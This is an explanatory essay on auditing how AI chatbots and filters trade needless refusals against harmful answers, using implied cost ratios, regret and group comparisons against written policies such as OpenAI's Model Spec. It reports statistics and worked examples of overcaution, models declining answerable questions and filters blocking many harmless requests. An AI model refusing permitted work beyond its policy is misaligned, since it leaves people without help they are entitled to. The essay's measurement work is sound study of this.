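A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and needlessly declining loses 2. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering an answerable question is worthwhile when p − (1 − p)L ≥ −2, which means

p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L).

A model should answer when it is at least 50% sure if L is 5, and when it is at least 86% sure if L is 20.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models and scored them from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly than Gemini 3.6 Flash (75% against 62%) but scored lower overall (0.73 against 0.82). We can use the published rates to see why if we count declining to answer as acting.

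| Model | Declined when it should | Declined when it shouldn't | d′ | c | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 3% | 2.2 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 23% | 2.1 | −0.32 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 79% | 12% | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high reasoning | 63% | 4% | 2.1 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Sol and Gemini were about equally good at telling which questions to decline, but their implied cost ratios differed by a factor of 12. Similarly, reasoning made Luna readier to answer questions it should have declined, but barely changed its ability to tell which ones those were (d′). Luna also solved many more problems with reasoning.

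Unlike the triage study, UtilityBench doesn't state the costs to the models, so a low score could mean a model misjudged the consequences, or judged them correctly but didn't act on them. Lei and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked models to consider the risk before answering. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 0.61 to 0.75, but Luna's only from 0.63 to 0.64, while a simple hint about refusing raised Luna's to 0.70. Stating each question's cost in the prompt would help show whether Luna had trouble estimating the consequences or acting on them.

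## How should a recovered cost ratio be compared with the intended policy?

In the experiments on stated costs, researchers chose a ratio and wrote it into the prompt. The owner of a deployed system more often has a policy that describes good behaviour in words. To check whether the system follows that policy, an auditor has to turn the policy into an intended cost ratio, recover the system's actual ratio under matching conditions, and work out how much any difference matters.

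### What written policies imply

Some policies come close to stating a cost ratio. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, might misuse them. These figures are break-even probabilities, so if Claude should refuse a request that 1 in 1,000 senders would misuse, a miss must be at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1 in a million, it must be at least 999,999 times as bad.

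For a request that can do little damage, the same reasoning gives a ratio below 0.67 if Claude should still answer when 60% of senders mean harm. A single policy can therefore imply ratios that differ by a factor of more than a million, so the auditor has to decide which ratio applies to each request.

The most extreme thresholds are almost impossible to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in a million senders misuse a given kind of request, an auditor would need about three million answered requests with no misuse. In practice, such a threshold works much like a ban on the whole topic.

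OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, relies more on rules and priorities. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes that value as staying within firm safety boundaries and considering the likely consequences of a model's actions. An auditor can't learn from either part how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Models following the document still have to make that trade-off, because the five values often conflict, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

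The firm boundaries are no easier to convert into a cost ratio. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that nobody should ever be able to use the models to facilitate terrorism or the creation of biological weapons, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 update left the red lines unchanged. Taken literally, "never" means an infinite cost ratio and a break-even probability of zero. A chatbot that applied it would refuse every chemistry question, since the chance that the sender is a terrorist is never exactly zero. OpenAI evidently doesn't want that, because it also promises users of its consumer products easy access to safety-critical information. The rule specifies what a model should do once it is sure enough that a request crosses the line, but not how sure it has to be.

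The October 2025 edition also tells models to default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. For a chatbot, inaction presumably means declining, and declining counts as acting in a refusal test. The default therefore suggests a ratio above 1 for such conflicts, but not how far above.

Worked examples could narrow the range. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the document guides models through grey areas "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule", and that its examples often use hard prompts near a decision boundary. Suppose OpenAI published an example in which the model should answer a request, and 1 in 200 people who send it mean harm. The intended ratio for that request would then be below 199. But Mowshowitz objects that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the examples added in October. If so, those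 examples, like clear-cut test cases, barely narrow the range, because almost any cost ratio would lead to the same answer.

### Asking the policy's authors

When a policy gives no number, an auditor can try to get one from the people who wrote it. Asking them how many needless refusals equal one harmful answer is unlikely to work well. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) cite evidence in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* that people find it harder to reason about such trade-offs in the abstract than to decide individual cases. Their method therefore shows an expert one case at a time and infers the threshold from the decisions, as in inverse decision theory, except that an algorithm picks each case.

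The algorithm tracks how plausible each threshold is and sets each question at the midpoint, the value with half the plausibility on either side. Robertson and colleagues start by spreading plausibility evenly over thresholds from 0 to 1. For safety policies, it makes more sense to spread it evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, since the policy's authors might mean 5 or 5,000. The table shows five questions put to authors whose intended ratio is 50, starting with a range from 1 to 10,000.

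| Share of senders who mean harm | Authors' decision | Remaining range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 101 | Answer | 1 to 100 |
| 1 in 11 | Refuse | 10 to 100 |
| 1 in 33 | Refuse | 32 to 100 |
| 1 in 57 | Answer | 32 to 56 |
| 1 in 43 | Refuse | 42 to 56 |

People make mistakes, so the algorithm can also treat each answer as only probably right. If the auditor gives each answer an 80% chance of being correct, the first answer in the table leaves a 20% chance that the ratio is above 100. The next question is then about a ratio of 18 instead of 10, and later answers can correct an early mistake. Robertson and colleagues prove that when the answers are always right, no other way of choosing cases gives a smaller expected error in the threshold.

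The people who write a policy may also disagree. Robertson and colleagues treat a group of experts as one expert whose threshold varies at random, and use majority votes to find the median. If five policy writers favour ratios of 10, 20, 50, 80 and 500, the median is 50, while the average is 132. Raising the highest figure to 5,000 wouldn't change the median. The auditor should still report the spread, because people whose ratios range from 10 to 500 haven't really agreed on a policy. OpenAI reports that writing trade-offs down precisely often makes consensus possible, because it makes the disagreements concrete.

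Even if everyone consulted agrees on a cost ratio, it may suit only one setting. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* argues that no set of costs is right for everyone, since a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs. An intended ratio should therefore be recorded along with the deployment it is for and who chose it.

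This method's weak point is that someone has to know the share of harmful senders for each case. Suppose the true share is 1 in 51 but the authors think it is 1 in 11. If they refuse, they have shown only that their ratio is at least 10, but the auditor will record at least 50. Telling them the true share would prevent this error but make the question more abstract, and the method was meant to avoid abstract questions. A sensible compromise is to show them the full request along with the share, and to repeat some cases without the share.

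### Matching the conditions

Suppose the intended cost ratio is 50. The auditor must calculate the system's ratio using the base rate to which the policy applies. If 1% of real requests are harmful and a filter's threshold matches the policy exactly, an auditor who tests it on a balanced benchmark and forgets to adjust for the base rate will calculate a ratio of about 0.5 instead of 50.

The labels must also follow the policy, not the grader's own views. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Writing the plan complies with the policy, and demanding an ethical justification first violates it. A grader who disapproved of tobacco companies might label the plan as a miss, which would make the model's cost ratio look too low.

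Instructions can change the correct label too. Under the Model Spec, a user who asks for a mocking "roast" overrides a default against abusive language, so insults that would be a violation in one conversation can be acceptable in another. Graders who see only the model's reply would mislabel many such cases.

An auditor should also check which version of the policy a system was meant to follow. OpenAI says it usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that its production models don't yet fully reflect it. A mismatch just after an update may be a delay the company already knows about. The Spec also covers only the model, whereas users interact with a product that includes monitors and other safeguards. A ratio recovered from the whole product could therefore differ from the intended one even if the model follows the Spec exactly.

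The recovered ratio then needs an interval. Suppose that in the auditor's test, a filter blocks 62 of 200 harmful requests and 13 of 2,000 harmless ones. At a base rate of 1%, the usual formulas give a ratio of 5.1, with an approximate 95% interval from 3.1 to 8.3. If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the range widens to 1.6 to 17. The whole range is well below the policy's 50, so the auditor can be confident that the filter puts too little weight on misses, provided that the scores are roughly normal with equal variances. If the range had included 50, the filter might have followed the policy, or the test might have been too small to show that it didn't.

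### Measuring the gap by its cost

Regret measures how much damage a system does by acting on a cost ratio of 5 instead of the intended 50. It is the expected cost of the system's actual threshold minus that of the best threshold available to it, with both costs calculated using the intended ratio. The ratios alone don't show the damage, even when they are far apart.

Take 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a filter with a d′ of 2. If one false alarm costs 1 and the intended ratio is 50, then

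cost = false alarms + 50 × misses.

The best line blocks 74.5% of harmful requests and 9.0% of harmless ones. That produces 89 false alarms and 2.55 misses, for a cost of about 217. The table compares it with four other lines. (Costs and regrets are rounded separately, here and below.)

| Ratio implied by the line | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 requests | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
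| 5 | 31% | 0.6% | 351 | 134 |
| 25 | 62% | 4.6% | 234 | 17 |
| 50 (intended) | 74% | 9.0% | 217 | 0 |
| 99 | 84% | 15.9% | 236 | 20 |
| 500 | 96% | 42.5% | 438 | 221 |

Without any filter, the cost would be 500. Halving or doubling the ratio raises the cost less than a tenth above its minimum, because blocking a case near the best threshold has nearly the same expected cost as letting it through. A tenfold error raises the cost far more. Here, a ratio that is too high is worse than one that is too low, since a threshold that implies a ratio of 500 blocks more than four in ten harmless requests.

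Because the region around the best line is flat, the auditor only needs to know whether the ratio is wrong by enough to matter, not whether it is 45 or 55. For the same reason, authors who can't choose between 42 and 56 don't need to deliberate for long.

Regret is still measured in false alarms, so someone has to judge how bad one false alarm is. A regret of 134 false alarms per 1,000 requests may not justify an engineering project if each one takes a few seconds of a user's time, but it probably does if each one sends a patient on a wasted trip to hospital.

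### Separate ratios for categories and groups

A policy that treats weapons and rudeness differently needs a separate comparison for each. Suppose a filter handles 1,000 requests in each category, again with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1%, and a false alarm costs the same in both. The intended ratio is 500 for weapons and 5 for rudeness, but the filter uses the same threshold for both, which implies a ratio of 50.

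| Category | Intended ratio | Cost with the filter's line | Lowest possible cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 500 | 1,365 | 596 | 768 |
| Rudeness | 5 | 102 | 41 | 61 |

An auditor who pooled the categories and used 50 as a compromise target would find no regret, even though the filter is too lenient about weapons and too strict about rudeness.

The same check applies to groups of people. Laidlaw and Russell let the costs depend on a sensitive attribute and estimate the break-even probability separately for each group defined by that attribute. Their example is a doctor who may weigh errors differently for patients with and without insurance.

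Comparing refusal rates wouldn't show whether a chatbot applies the same cost ratio in different languages. Suppose 10% of English requests and 30% of Spanish requests carry a 10% risk of harm, and the rest carry almost none. A chatbot that refuses requests with a risk of 2% or more has a cost ratio of 49 in both languages, but it refuses 10% of English requests and 30% of Spanish ones. A second chatbot has a threshold of 5% in English and 2% in Spanish, so its cost ratios are 19 and 49, but its refusal rates are the same as the first chatbot's. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs requests with risks between 2% and 5%, which the second chatbot answers in English and refuses in Spanish.

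Laidlaw and Russell connect this test to a fairness standard called group calibration. A rule meets the standard if it acts whenever some score passes a single cutoff, and if, given the score, a person's group provides no further information about whether acting is warranted. They prove that a decision maker who minimises expected cost meets the standard when the break-even probability is the same for every group. The decision maker fails to meet it if the probabilities differ and some cases fall between them.

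A difference in the ratio between groups may be intended. OpenAI, for example, adds safeguards for users under 18, so the auditor should compare teenagers' ratio with the one intended for teenagers. A policy would normally intend the same ratio for every language, so any gap between languages would need an explanation.

Testing every combination takes a lot of data. The Anthropic system card discussed earlier covers 112 combinations of 16 policy areas and seven languages. In the earlier calculation, recovering a ratio of 99 fairly precisely took about 2,200 decisions, so testing all 112 would take almost 250,000. Even if all 112 ratios matched the policy, five or six of the 95% intervals would exclude the intended value by chance. It is more practical to choose a few comparisons in advance, where the stakes are highest or a difference would be hardest to justify.

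### Is the line wrong, or the discrimination?

A system with zero regret can still perform badly, because regret measures only how far it falls short of the best it could achieve at its own level of discriminability. All the systems in the next table receive the same traffic as before, with an intended ratio of 50.

| d′ | Ratio implied by the line | Cost per 1,000 requests | Lowest cost at this d′ | Regret |
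|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 404 | 404 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 351 | 217 | 134 |
| 3 | 5 | 160 | 92 | 67 |

The filter with a d′ of 1 has the highest cost even though it follows the policy exactly. Moving its threshold in either direction would increase that cost, so its owner needs a stronger model, more context about each request or a second check. The filter with a d′ of 2 could cut its cost by 134 if its threshold were moved to match the policy. The filter with a d′ of 3 has the same misplaced threshold, but this adds half as much cost because fewer cases are doubtful.

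*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* makes the same distinction for emergency triage. A model that can't recognise an emergency needs better diagnostic ability, whereas one that weighs the errors wrongly needs explicit priorities. According to the study, testing only a model's default behaviour can't separate the two problems. A classifier's owner can separate them by trying other thresholds, and a language model's owner can do so by stating different cost ratios in the prompt. If any of these settings brings the cost of errors down to an acceptable level, the problem was the model's decision threshold; otherwise, the model can't tell the cases apart well enough.

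### Why training with the intended ratio can backfire

One way to correct a misplaced line is to build the intended ratio into training by penalising errors on harmful cases more heavily. *Misaligned by Design* tested this on chest X-rays, giving one condition at a time 99 times the weight of any other. The researchers trained some networks with these weights and others without them, then used a formula to apply the same weights to the second group's predictions. The table gives averages over five runs. A lower weighted loss means better probabilities, and a higher utility means better final classifications.

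| Condition with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

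Applying the weights after training gave a lower loss than training with them for every condition, even though the weighted networks had been trained to minimise that loss. For pneumonia, the worst run with weights applied afterwards had a lower loss (0.755) than the best run with weighted training (0.796). The benefit for final classifications was smaller, about 6% for pneumonia and nothing for two conditions. The researchers expected this, because a somewhat better probability often leaves the classification unchanged.

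Their explanation is that a classifier has two tasks, learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to predict. Heavy weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. With two classes and a 99-to-1 weighting, the best prediction is 92% for a patient with a 10% risk of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% risk. A network that learns to distinguish these two patients barely changes its predictions, so its loss barely falls. Without the weights, the best predictions would be 10% and 50%, so learning the difference would change its predictions much more.

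Without the adjustment, however, networks trained without weights did significantly worse on the weighted measures than networks trained with weights. Weighted training might also work better when the early stages of learning are very easy, according to the paper.

This is good evidence about image classifiers at one extreme ratio, and the researchers found a similar pattern with photographs of everyday objects. It is weaker evidence about chatbots. Developers can adjust the score of a classifier or a probe after training, but a chatbot that writes a refusal has no such score, so its developers may have to rely on training or prompts. If a system does have a score, it is safer to train it to estimate probabilities well and then set the threshold at 1/(1 + intended ratio).

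### Can a ratio represent a policy at all?

Comparing a recovered cost ratio with a policy assumes that the policy is a trade-off between two errors. Critics can reasonably object that real policies contain rules, rights and harms of very different sizes. Mowshowitz describes the values in OpenAI's Model Spec as deontological, that is, as principles about which actions are right rather than instructions to minimise a total cost. OpenAI also divides the document into hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and defaults, which they can.

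For hard rules, the objection is largely correct when the case is clear. If someone plainly asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse, so the right measure is how often it breaks the rule, not its cost ratio. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Such a test can find broken rules, but if few of the scenarios are doubtful, models with very different cost ratios could all get a perfect score.

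OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives. A rule against helping people build explosives doesn't settle how the model should respond, because the request doesn't show whether the rule applies. Any way of handling many such requests will produce some rate of needless refusals and some rate of harmful answers.

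Some policies limit the rate of one error instead of weighing the two errors against each other. In that article, OpenAI describes its training method as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints. Suppose a constraint let through at most 5% of harmful requests. With a base rate of 1%, a filter that just met this limit would have an implied ratio of about 360 if its d′ were 2, and about 153 if its d′ were 3. As with a false-alarm budget, no fixed ratio can represent such a policy. An auditor should check the limit directly and treat the ratio as what the limit implies for the current system.

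Rights are harder to accommodate in a cost ratio. OpenAI's promise of access to safety-critical information could mean that a chatbot should tell someone how to respond to an overdose, even if refusing all such requests would prevent slightly more harm overall. Giving false alarms a very high cost in that category would reproduce most of the right decisions, but would still allow enough prevented harm to outweigh the promise. Regret also ignores how refusals are distributed, because it adds up costs over everyone. It is the same whether a thousand people each suffer one needless refusal or one person suffers a thousand. The group comparison catches some of these cases, but whoever writes the policy has to specify which people and which kinds of request must not lose out, whatever the total cost.

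Harms of different sizes are less of a problem, because the intended ratio can vary by category, as it did for weapons and rudeness. But if the auditor can add a new category for every decision that doesn't fit, some set of ratios will match whatever the system does, and no system can fail the comparison. She should therefore use the policy's text to fix the categories before looking at the system's decisions.

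The comparison can also include a third action, a partial answer. OpenAI now trains its models to give "safe completions" to requests like the firework question, which can mean helping in general terms while leaving out dangerous detail. The policy then needs two thresholds, one between a full and a partial answer and one between a partial answer and a refusal. In the earlier example, which had a ratio of 10, these were 3.2% and 41%, assuming a partial answer does 10% as much harm as a full one.

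The same two thresholds also fit a cost ratio of 15 if a partial answer does 5% as much harm as a full one, or 4.3 if it does 30% as much, provided its cost to harmless users changes to match. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by comparing the intended and observed thresholds directly. To convert them into a cost ratio, she needs the authors to estimate how much harm a partial answer does.
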